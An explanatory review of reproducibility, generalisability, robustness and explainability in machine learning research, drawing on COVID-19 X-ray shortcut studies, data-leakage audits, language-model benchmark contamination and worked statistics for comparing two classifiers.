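# Explainability, reproducibility, generalisability and robustness in machine learning research

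## What the four demands are and why they are made together

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Researchers collect cases for which they know the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match those answers. The usual evidence that the resulting model works is a high score on new cases. Scientific academies, conference organisers and regulators now want four more things. Other researchers should be able to arrive at the same result (reproducibility). The model should work on data from other places and times (generalisability), and its answers should stay correct when something alters the input (robustness). People should also be able to find out what the answers depend on (explainability).

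### Models, data and scores

In an invented example, a research team collects chest X-rays from two hospitals, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The team uses them to build a classifier, a program that takes an X-ray and returns one of the two labels. The classifier correctly labels 920 of 1,000 X-rays that the team did not use to build it, an accuracy of 92%. An older model correctly labels 900 of the same X-rays, or 90%. The team wants to publish the new classifier as an improvement and hopes that hospitals will use it.

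The classifier is a *model*: a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, of which a large neural network has millions. *Training* is the search for parameter values that make the outputs agree with the labels. Before training starts, the team divides its images into three sets. The training set fixes the parameters. The validation set serves for comparing versions of the model, say a larger network against a smaller one, and picking the best. The test set waits until the end and supplies the score for publication. The separation matters because a model can memorise its training images, and because the winner among fifty versions may simply have had luck with the validation images. If information from the test images seeps into either step, the published score comes out too high, a fault known as data leakage. (In medicine "validation" has another sense as well. *External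 validation* means testing a finished model on data from elsewhere or from a later date, without refitting it.)

Training also involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the images arrive in random order. The *random seed* is the number that fixes these choices. A run with another seed gives a slightly different model and usually a slightly different score. To compare models from many groups, researchers often use a *benchmark*, a shared dataset with a fixed task and an agreed way of scoring.

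Any test score is evidence about one *data distribution* D, the mix of patients, diseases, scanners and labelling habits from which the images came. The team's 92% is an estimate of the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the model and (x, y) is a new image and its correct label drawn from D. It gives no direct information about another distribution D′, with older patients or a different make of scanner.

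### The four demands

*Reproducibility* means that independent investigators reach the same result or conclusion using what the original team documented and shared. For the pneumonia classifier, a second group would follow the team's description, using its code and images if the team can release them, and get close to 920 out of 1,000. How close the two results must be is a matter of degree.

*Generalisability* means that a model or finding holds for data, places, times or populations other than those used to develop it. In the notation above, f(x) = y about as often under D′ as under D. If the classifier's accuracy drops from 92% to 75% at a third hospital, it has failed to generalise, however carefully the team ran its own test.

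*Robustness* concerns a single image. If x changes to x′ while the patient stays the same, the output should still equal y. The change may be accidental, such as noise, blur or a new scanner. It may also be deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. Robustness overlaps with generalisability, since a hospital that replaces its scanner alters every image and thereby shifts the whole distribution.

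*Explainability* means that people can learn what a model's outputs depend on. One way to achieve this is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. The other is to use a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes the behaviour of a model after it has been trained. Post-hoc explanations vary in faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what the model computes.

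Trust and trustworthiness are different, though people often use "trust" to sum up all four demands. Trust is an attitude that a doctor or a regulator may have towards a system, and trustworthiness is whatever in the system would justify that attitude. Oneto and Chicco (2025), in *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the system that emerges from technical robustness, ethical responsibility and knowledge of the field of use. They also collect rival definitions from the medical literature. One, from Park and colleagues, ties trustworthiness to interpretable information that raises users' confidence in a diagnosis. This is closer to trust, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation would satisfy it.

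The vocabulary can also cause confusion, so the organisers of the 2019 reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, needed fixed terms. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) adopted a grid that sorts repeated studies by whether they use the same data as the original study and whether they use the same analysis.

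| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | Reproducible | Robust |
| **Different data** | Replicable | Generalisable |

If a second group runs the pneumonia team's code on the team's images and gets 92% again, the result is reproducible. If the group writes its own code from the paper's description and still gets about 92% on those images, the result is robust. If the original code gives a similar result on new X-rays from a similar source, the result is replicable. If new code and new images lead to the same conclusion, the result is generalisable.

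In this grid, "robust" describes a finding that holds up when the analysis changes, whereas in most other machine learning work it describes a model whose output holds up when the input changes. The two have little to do with each other. A finding such as "the new classifier beats the old one" can hold up under every reimplementation even if both classifiers fail on blurred images. The meaning of "generalisable" also varies. A hospital that tests the finished classifier on its own patients changes the data but keeps the model. In the grid, this is closest to "replicable", but almost anyone in medicine would call it a test of generalisability. Explainability is not in the grid because it is not about repeating a study.

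### COVID-19 detection on chest images

Research on COVID-19 in 2020 shows what can go wrong when a high score is the only evidence for a model. Within months of the first cases, hundreds of manuscripts described models that detect the disease, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for all such work from 1 January to 3 October 2020. For X-rays, the papers that used the two best-performing families of neural network reported accuracies of 88% to 99%.

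The search produced 2,212 papers. Screening by title and abstract left 415, and reading the full texts left 319. Pairs of reviewers then checked whether each paper documented its method well enough for someone else to repeat it. Sixty-one papers passed, and the reviewers judged none of them to be of potential clinical use.

Most papers were rejected because they documented their methods too poorly to be reproduced. The reviewers rejected 215 of the 254 papers on deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Of these, 132 did not sufficiently explain how the final model was chosen, and 125 gave too little detail on how the images were prepared, for instance by resizing or cropping. Among the 37 deep learning papers that passed, 29 had no external validation and 30 had no analysis of robustness or sensitivity. Of all 61 papers that passed, 13 claimed external validation, but one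 of those used an "external" dataset that contained its own training data. Its authors had not noticed, because public collections of COVID-19 images often incorporated one another and were re-released under new names.

Flaws in the data also made errors likely. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their examples of pneumonia without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can score well on such data by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from every image and could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) COVID-19 itself could also be predicted from images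 without lungs, with an AUC of 0.68.

The verdict of "none" applies only to papers as written in the first ten months of the pandemic. The reviewers ignored details that appeared only in a linked code repository, and they acknowledge that their filter removed several high-quality papers from prominent journals. The 258 papers that failed the filter may include good models, but the reviewers' complaint was that nobody could tell from the text.

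In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays actually respond to. They followed the common practice of taking positive and negative cases from different sources: 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of images from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with disease. The trained network performed well on unused images from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain.

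The team then swapped the datasets, training on the Spanish images and testing on the first collection. The score fell again, even though the positive and negative Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so mismatched label definitions were unlikely to be the cause.

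To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, which show left and right on an X-ray, or arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the positive collection. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. The network changed the lungs in the way a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders of the images.

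These pictures suggested which features the model might be relying on, and an experiment on the images gave firmer evidence. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Shifting the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which is consistent with a difference in how patients were positioned in the two sources.

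Testing a model at another hospital, as is usually advised, may not expose every shortcut. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in both datasets, and the same differences in patient positioning appeared in both. A model that exploits such cues could keep part of its score at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to lung disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They measured the loss of half that performance in Spain, but inferred how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts. They also trained their own networks in the manner of the published ones, so any particular published model would need its own test.

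A later paper, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, supports this diagnosis. It describes shortcut learning of this kind as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models, and adds that the problem occurs with other diseases and that more data does not necessarily cure it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets with networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection seems to help, at least against the cues for which detectors exist.

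### Why one demand cannot stand in for another

Publishing the code and data would not have exposed the markers. Anyone who trained the same network on the same two collections would have reproduced the high score, which was an artefact of the markers in the images. Pineau and colleagues report a related objection to conferences that expect authors to submit code. Reusing the code may repeat its mistakes, so a fresh implementation from the written description has its own value. They still favour sharing code because errors are much easier to find when people can read it.

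The test in Spain exposed at least a large part of the fault. But a test at one more hospital covers only the conditions at that hospital. The invented pneumonia classifier might score 91% at a third hospital with well-kept equipment and then fail on a grainy image from a portable machine. Tests with artificial noise would reveal that weakness but could miss others. A classifier whose output depends on a bold letter in the corner of the image will probably give the same output under moderate blur, because the letter stays legible. It would therefore appear robust when tested on images from its home hospitals.

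At best, a saliency map that highlights the letter is a perfectly faithful description of a useless model. Problems arise when readers treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the model is good.

The demands also depend on one another in practice. Outsiders can test a model on their own patients only if its authors release it or describe it well enough for them to rebuild it. An explanation can show them which test to run next, as the saliency maps did with the markers. *Ten simple rules for navigating AI in science* (Crilly, Malivert and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explainable models also help with reproducibility, because an explanation can reveal where a model behaves inconsistently.

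### Who makes the demands, and on what grounds

In *Science in the Age of AI* (2024), a working group of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, found that the black-box and often proprietary nature of AI tools limits the reproducibility of research that uses them. The barriers it listed were poor documentation, restricted access to code, data and computing power, and a lack of understanding of how the tools reach their conclusions. In the news release for the report, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), the group's chair, Alison Noble, likened AI systems to a scientific peer. Their insights may be valuable, she said, but "you would expect to be able to verify them yourself". Explainability is treated here as a means of checking. More than 100 researchers contributed through interviews, workshops and other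 activities, so the report is good evidence of what scientists worry about, but weaker evidence of how often the problems occur.

Regulators have their own list. The Global Coalition for Regulatory Science Research brings together 16 agencies that oversee food and medicines. Its taskforce on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, proposed the TREAT principle of trustworthiness, reproducibility, explainability, applicability and transparency. *Is regulatory science ready for artificial intelligence?* (Hartung, Whelan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a conference where about 200 people discussed extending the principle to all AI in regulation. Participants agreed that trust matters most, but not on what makes an AI system trustworthy or how to measure it.

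Their objections covered nearly every item on the list. Training can yield different models that are equally accurate, so some participants wanted reproducibility to mean consistent performance instead of an identical model. Generative systems are even harder to fit to the definition because they produce new text or images on each run. Some thought applicability, the requirement to state the domain in which a model's performance is known, was too rigid for systems that change. Another objection was that transparency might discourage companies from innovating. Some also argued that explainability matters less if a model is consistently reliable, much as people seldom ask a reliable colleague to justify every action.

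That last argument is persuasive when the record of reliability is long and varied. The COVID-19 models show how it fails when the record is narrow. They were consistently right on images from the sources they were trained on, and even some success at a second hospital would not have shown that they were reliable, because some of the cues they relied on were also present there.

Advice to researchers covers more of the four demands. Crilly and colleagues, ten scientists writing from their own experience with AI in fields from plant biology to physics, discuss all four together and warn that weak interpretability and generalisability make reproducibility harder. Oneto and Chicco set out measurable criteria for biomedical models and also address ethics.

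| List | Reproducibility | Generalisability | Robustness | Explainability | Among its additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, executive summary | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes | Open science, environmental cost |
| TREAT, in Hartung and colleagues | Yes | "Applicability" instead | No letter of its own | Yes | Trustworthiness, transparency |
| Oneto and Chicco, list of metrics | Yes, as replicability | Not listed, though the text warns of models that fail to generalise | Yes | Yes | Fairness, privacy, accountability |
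| Crilly and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairness, estimates of uncertainty |

"Applicability" is a narrower requirement than generalisability. A model meets it if its developers state where the model works, even if that is a single hospital. This may be enough for a regulator approving a defined use, but a researcher who claims to have found a general method needs more. Longer guidelines such as FUTURE-AI and REFORMS turn lists of this kind into itemised recommendations.

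Machine learning researchers are more willing to value some of these properties than to admit that their own work lacks them. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers to develop a tool that helps authors state the limitations of their studies. They listed limits on generalisability and robustness among the common types. They also cite an analysis by Birhane and colleagues in which generalisability was the third most common value in highly cited machine learning papers. Yet they found that the field lacks settled norms for disclosing limitations, and saw signs that researchers fear rejection if they are candid.

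A model could meet all four demands without being fair or protecting privacy. The pneumonia classifier might keep its 92% at every hospital and still miss far more cases in women than in men. Adding fairness and privacy to the list makes it harder to satisfy. Oneto and Chicco point out that many of the properties people want from a model are mutually incompatible. They give privacy as an example, since strict confidentiality calls for cryptographic methods, which severely restrict the choice of algorithm and require more computation.

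## Stating the claim and keeping test data separate

The first task in a study is to write down the claim it will test, before anyone has seen a result. "Our classifier detects pneumonia" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the invented classifier would be that it has a higher AUC than the older model on chest X-rays of adults who arrive at the two hospitals next year. This names a population, a measure and a comparison. In *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, the form that goes with the REFORMS guideline, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask for the population in the first item and the reason for choosing it in the second.

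If the team leaves a choice open at this stage, it can later make that choice in its own favour, perhaps without noticing. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared two standard methods on 100 datasets: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On 31% of the datasets, which method did better depended on which of six common measures Roth used. A measure can also be unsuitable for the task. If 5% of the X-rays show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate.

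### Choosing the split

Once the claim is on paper, it largely settles how to divide the data.

| The claim is about | Split the data | What a random split of images would hide |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same two hospitals | By patient, with all X-rays of one person on one side | The model may recognise people |
| Next year's patients | By date, training on the earlier images | The model has already learned from the period it is supposed to predict |
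| Patients at other hospitals | By hospital | The model may depend on local equipment and habits |
| More images like those collected, one per patient | At random | Nothing, if the images are otherwise unrelated |

A team can easily put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets by accident. Suppose a patient has ten X-rays during a two-week hospital stay, and the team independently assigns each image to the test set with a probability of 20%. The chance that the patient appears in both sets is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰, or about 89%. The model can then predict the label of a test image by matching a pacemaker or the shape of a ribcage to a training image.

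Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, accept such overlap when the claim is about data with the same overlap. If the hospitals want to monitor patients whose data trained the model, a test on those patients is fair. The pneumonia team's claim is about next year's arrivals, so the team needs to split its data by date and decide how to handle returning patients.

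Stricter splits have drawbacks. With two hospitals, a split by hospital leaves one for training and one for testing, and results from a single test site are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a third (external validation is covered below). The team may also not know which cases are related. Proteins come in families, for example, and a random split can put close relatives on both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the general problem of splitting data with unknown dependencies as hard.

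### Types of data leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three families. The first family covers every failure to keep training and test data apart. In the simplest case, there is no test set, and researchers score the model on the cases used to train it. More often, they split the data too late. A team with few pneumonia images might copy them until both labels are equally common and only then split the data, so that copies of the same image end up in both the training and test sets. Duplicates already present in a dataset can cause the same problem, as in the merged COVID-19 collections. A team can check for leakage by splitting the data first, repeating every later step on the training part alone, and seeing whether the score falls. Another check is to run the whole procedure on random labels, on which a procedure without leakage should score no better than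 guessing.

The second family consists of features, or inputs, that the model should not use. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In the pneumonia example, an order for antibiotics would be the same kind of feature. It is a warning sign when nearly all of a model's score depends on one feature, but only someone who knows the field can say whether that feature would be available and informative when the prediction is made.

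In the third family, the test data do not match the claim. They may predate the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or be an unrepresentative selection. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the test easier than diagnosis in a clinic. A steep fall in the score when the data are split by date or by person reveals the first two problems. To find the third, a reader has to compare the list of excluded cases with the claim. Calling this family "leakage" stretches the word, since the model in the autism study received no information it should not have had. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also produces a score too high for the claim.

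People often notice data leakage because a result looks odd. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car maker and found that the engineers relied more on general considerations and anomalies in performance than on dedicated tools.

Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a published system for rescue drones that recognised ten gestures with an accuracy above 99%. Its data came from six people, and its developers had divided the video frames at random, 90% for training and 10% for testing. Ten percent of six people is less than one person, so the same people had to appear in both sets. The results were also suspicious because the system hardly ever confused two gestures and was slightly more accurate on the test frames than on the training frames.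 The second sign is weak by itself, because some training techniques lower a network's accuracy during training but not during testing. The split proves that the sets overlapped, but Varga gives no accuracy for a split by person, so it is unknown how much the overlap inflated the result.

### Accurate predictions from noise

Some leaks look like sensible data preparation. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, demonstrates one with simulated data. The example has 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and each case has 5,000 random features unrelated to its class. Any classifier must therefore be wrong on 50% of new cases.

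The faulty procedure first selects the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 cases. A classifier then uses these features to give each case the class of its most similar training case. The procedure estimates the classifier's error by *cross-validation*, which divides the cases into folds, trains on all but one fold, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been tested. The estimated error, averaged over 50 simulations, is 3%.

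Across 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the class has a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the top 2% will have correlations beyond roughly ±0.33 by chance. Because the procedure selected these 100 features using every case, including those later used for testing, the chance correlations also hold in the test cases. Together, the 100 weak correlations produce a classifier that appears nearly perfect. The remedy is to select the 100 features afresh for each fold, using only the training cases. The selected features then have no relation to the class in the cases left out, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

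Researchers still make this mistake with real data. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) audited 101 papers that try to recognise emotions from EEG, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, using the public dataset DEAP. Of the 37 papers that selected or condensed features, 27 appeared to have done so on the whole dataset, eight were unclear and two had done it correctly. When the auditors tried both ways, selecting features on all the data raised the accuracy of distinguishing pleasant and unpleasant emotions from 62.2% to 77.4%.

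A second fault was more common and did more harm. EEG researchers often cut one long recording, or trial, into short segments to obtain more examples. In 58 of the 101 papers, the segments of one trial seem to have gone into both training and test data. Khan and colleagues measured the effect by cutting the trials into more and more pieces:

| Test method | Whole trials | 6 segments per trial | 60 segments per trial |
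|---|---|---|---|
| Segments divided at random | About 53% | Over 90% | Nearly 100% |
| All segments of a trial kept together | About 52% | About 52% | About 52% |

With the trials kept together, the classifier was barely better than chance. The auditors then attached EEG sensors to a watermelon, labelled the recordings at random, and saw the same rise. The classifier had learned to recognise which recording a segment came from and inferred the label from that.

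Of the 101 papers, 88 had at least one of four faults. Khan and colleagues judged this from each paper's wording and concede that they could not always be certain. Only eight papers linked to code or a shared model, which might have resolved the uncertainty.

### The reanalysis of civil-war prediction

Political scientists predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Several papers reported that complex models did this far better than logistic regression, which the field had used for decades. To check these results, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers and found 124, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested on separate data. Full code and data were available for 12 of the 15.

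Four of the 12 papers contained errors. They were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models, and all had appeared in leading journals. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, describes each error in detail.

In the first paper, Muchlinski and colleagues compared a random forest with logistic regression. They filled in the many missing values in their data with estimates based on the values that were present, a step known as imputation. But they imputed the training and test data together and let the procedure use the outcomes of the test cases. If a test country's income was missing and the country had gone to war, the procedure could fill in an income typical of countries at war. The forest could then use that income to predict the war. Over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, so they tested their model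 almost entirely on values filled in this way.

Two published critiques had examined that paper, and its authors had revised their code in reply, but neither the critics nor the authors noticed the imputation. One of the critics, Wang, reused the imputed dataset for a new comparison and so inherited the error, as did a separate paper by Colaresi and Mahmood. Their results looked like independent support for the advantage of complex models.

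The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different fault. It predicted civil war using every variable in a well-known dataset, including some that recorded civil wars as counted by other datasets. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables, no model predicted better than assuming that each year would be like the last.

With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's paper, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had also raised logistic regression's scores, but the complex models were better at exploiting the false patterns.

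Kapoor and Narayanan found the four errors by reading the code, which they could do only because the original researchers had shared it. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, and rerunning the code did not expose them because it gave much the same results as those published. The results were therefore reproducible in the sense used in the previous section, even though they were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, under which a finding is reproducible only if the analysis is also correct.

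The reanalysis removes the evidence that complex models predict civil war better, but it does not prove that they cannot. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that their corrected version of the first paper still relies on a test set with 95% of its values missing. They also reran only one of the eight papers in which they had found no error, so more than four of the 12 papers may contain errors.

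### How common leakage is and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. In August 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By its latest update in May 2024, the list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers across 30 fields that together identified 648 affected papers.

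These counts grow whenever somebody audits another field, so they do not give a rate. A single review of legal research, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers, accounts for almost a quarter of the total, while a review in neuroimaging found 18 affected papers among 122. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

The counts also do not show which leaks are harmless and which are ruinous. Roth tried to measure the difference on 2,047 public datasets, mostly from the online repository OpenML. Each is a table of cases with two possible labels, and the median table has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Roth ran each analysis twice with the same folds and random seed, once correctly and once with a single deliberate fault, and took the difference in AUC as the effect of the fault.

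| Fault | Mean change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using all the data | 0.000 |
| Choosing features on all the data, fewer features than rows | +0.001 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test rows included | +0.021 |
| Picking the best of ten model configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
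| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 in one experiment, +0.016 in another |
| Splitting at random where the data change over time (14 datasets) | +0.023 |

The fault that textbooks stress was among those that mattered little. Researchers commonly rescale each input using its mean and spread, and computing these from all the data lets the test cases influence the training. Roth found that this did not measurably raise the score. Related steps, such as removing outliers or condensing the features, changed the AUC by less than 0.01. By contrast, selecting the best candidate by its test score inflated the result on 92% of the datasets. Duplicating test rows in the training data did the most harm with flexible models that can memorise single cases. At the highest rate of duplication, the inflation exceeded 0.07.

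The gains were largest on small datasets. With 50 rows, choosing among configurations on the test data added 0.115 and choosing among seeds added 0.137. With 10,000 rows, configurations still added 0.039, but seeds added only 0.005. Most of that 0.039 probably came from finding a model that really was better, not from leakage, because Roth's correct run took one configuration at random. Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the gain from configurations at the median dataset size, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows. This estimate assumes that different seeds produce equally good models.

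Preparing the data on the full set can do harm when the preparation uses the labels, which explains why the civil-war papers seem to contradict the finding that it is harmless. Rescaling does not use the labels, but the faulty imputation did. Replacing each category with its average label also uses them, and it added 0.021 in Roth's experiments, while turning categories into arbitrary numbers, which ignores the labels, added less than 0.001. How much of the data the step affects presumably matters too, and in the first civil-war paper it affected nearly all of it.

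Roth's ranking comes from a preprint by a single author, who also develops software to prevent these faults. A more important limitation for the pneumonia team is that it covers only tabular data, with no images, text or neural networks. Public datasets rarely keep the columns that identify people, so Roth could test the effect of splitting a group on only one dataset, where it was 0.01. The EEG audit found a rise of about 40 percentage points from splitting trials. A team with several X-rays per patient should give the EEG audit more weight than Roth's average.

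### Test questions in the training text of language models

Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks also circulate. A model may therefore have been trained on the questions used to test it. This problem, known as *contamination*, is equivalent to having duplicates in training and test data, except that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that none of the major commercial models has public training data, and names IBM's Granite models as an exception. The paper is an argument and contains no new measurements.

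Researchers with access to the training text can search it for long strings of words from the test. This catches copies but misses paraphrases and translations. Researchers without access can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Success is strong evidence that the model was trained on the question, but failure is weak evidence that it was not, since a model may retain an answer without being able to reproduce the source text.

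Another approach is to change details that should not matter. Mossel cites work by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models did worse on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, after the researchers changed names or numbers. Either memorised answers or a fragile method of solving the problems would produce such a drop, so the result casts doubt on the score but does not prove contamination.

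Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data cutoff. Mossel proposes such a comparison between older and newly derived knowledge. It is hard to make the new questions exactly as difficult as the old ones, and a small mismatch can change scores substantially. When Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images, whereas Roth attributes it to years of reusing the old test.

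Private tests keep their questions off the web, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a secret test set held by a third party where a field can arrange one. But a model that runs on its developer's computers receives the questions when it takes the test, so secrecy depends on what the developer does with them. Outsiders also cannot check secret questions for mistakes. Newly written questions are not in any model's training data at first, but once they are published, the next model may train on them. Scores can also leak information about a test even if no model has trained on its questions. If a developer tries ten versions of a model on a private test and releases the best, the same selection effect that Roth measured raises the published score.

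## Telling a real improvement from chance

Suppose the pneumonia team has avoided every data leak between its training and test images. Its classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 900 for the older model. That 2-percentage-point gap could still be luck, because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to a method's quality.

### Where the variation comes from

The test images come from a sample of patients, and another sample would contain more or fewer difficult cases. The data split also determines which images the model learns from. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Tuning is the search for good *hyperparameters*, settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Two searches of equal length seldom end at the same settings.

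A language model's results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the sampling of the answer. The model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of variation matters by training models on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in them, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. For tuning, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three common search methods.

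The choice of data caused the most variance, about as much as would be expected from the limited size of the test sets. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, roughly the same as the order of the examples or tuning. Together, these sources moved scores by about as much as a typical published improvement over the previous record.

Many researchers rerun a model with new starting weights and leave everything else alone. This helps less than it appears to, because runs that share a data split and a set of hyperparameters also share whatever luck came with them. If one run has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

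V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues observed a similar limit when they varied only the starting weights. However many runs they did, the average was never more precise than that of about two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the tuning matched the precision of between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and took no more computation.

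They therefore recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split. The pneumonia team would have to adapt that advice to fit its claim about next year's patients. It can resample patients, but randomly splitting images would bring back the leaks described above.

The sources of variation that matter also depend on the claim. If a hospital wants to install one finished classifier, the main uncertainty is the choice of test patients, and results from other random seeds are irrelevant. A claim that a training method produces better classifiers has to hold for other seeds and training samples too.

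### The pneumonia comparison in numbers

The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value that an unlimited test would give. For an accuracy p on n independent images, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.86 points for the new classifier and 0.95 for the old one. If the two scores were independent, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(0.86² + 0.95²), or about 1.28 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −0.5 to 4.5 points. This interval includes zero, so the test would not show that the new model is better.

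But the scores are not independent, because both models saw the same images and probably got many of the same ones wrong. A *paired* comparison takes this into account by comparing the models image by image. Suppose only the new model is right on 40 images, only the old model is right on 20, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 940. Only the 60 images where the results differ help show which model is better. Counting each image as +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 otherwise gives a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. The standard error falls to √(0.0596/1,000), or about 0.77 points, and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

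The same two accuracies can therefore support different conclusions. With 92 and 72 disagreements instead of 40 and 20, the gap would still be 2 points, but pairing would not help. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the percentages alone, so the team should publish the result for each image or at least the counts of disagreements.

This calculation covers one trained copy of each model. Suppose each model's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between single runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points, so one run per model is not enough to tell whether the method is better. The table shows the effect of more runs if the average gap remains 2 points.

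| Runs of each model | Standard error from seeds | 95% interval, seeds only | 95% interval, seeds and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | −0.8 to 4.8 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Five runs each are enough to rule out the seeds as the explanation, but including the uncertainty from the test images makes the result borderline. The last column is slightly conservative because the 0.77 already contains some of the noise from seeds. Beyond about 20 runs, the team would gain more from collecting new test images, since more runs don't reduce the error that comes from the test images.

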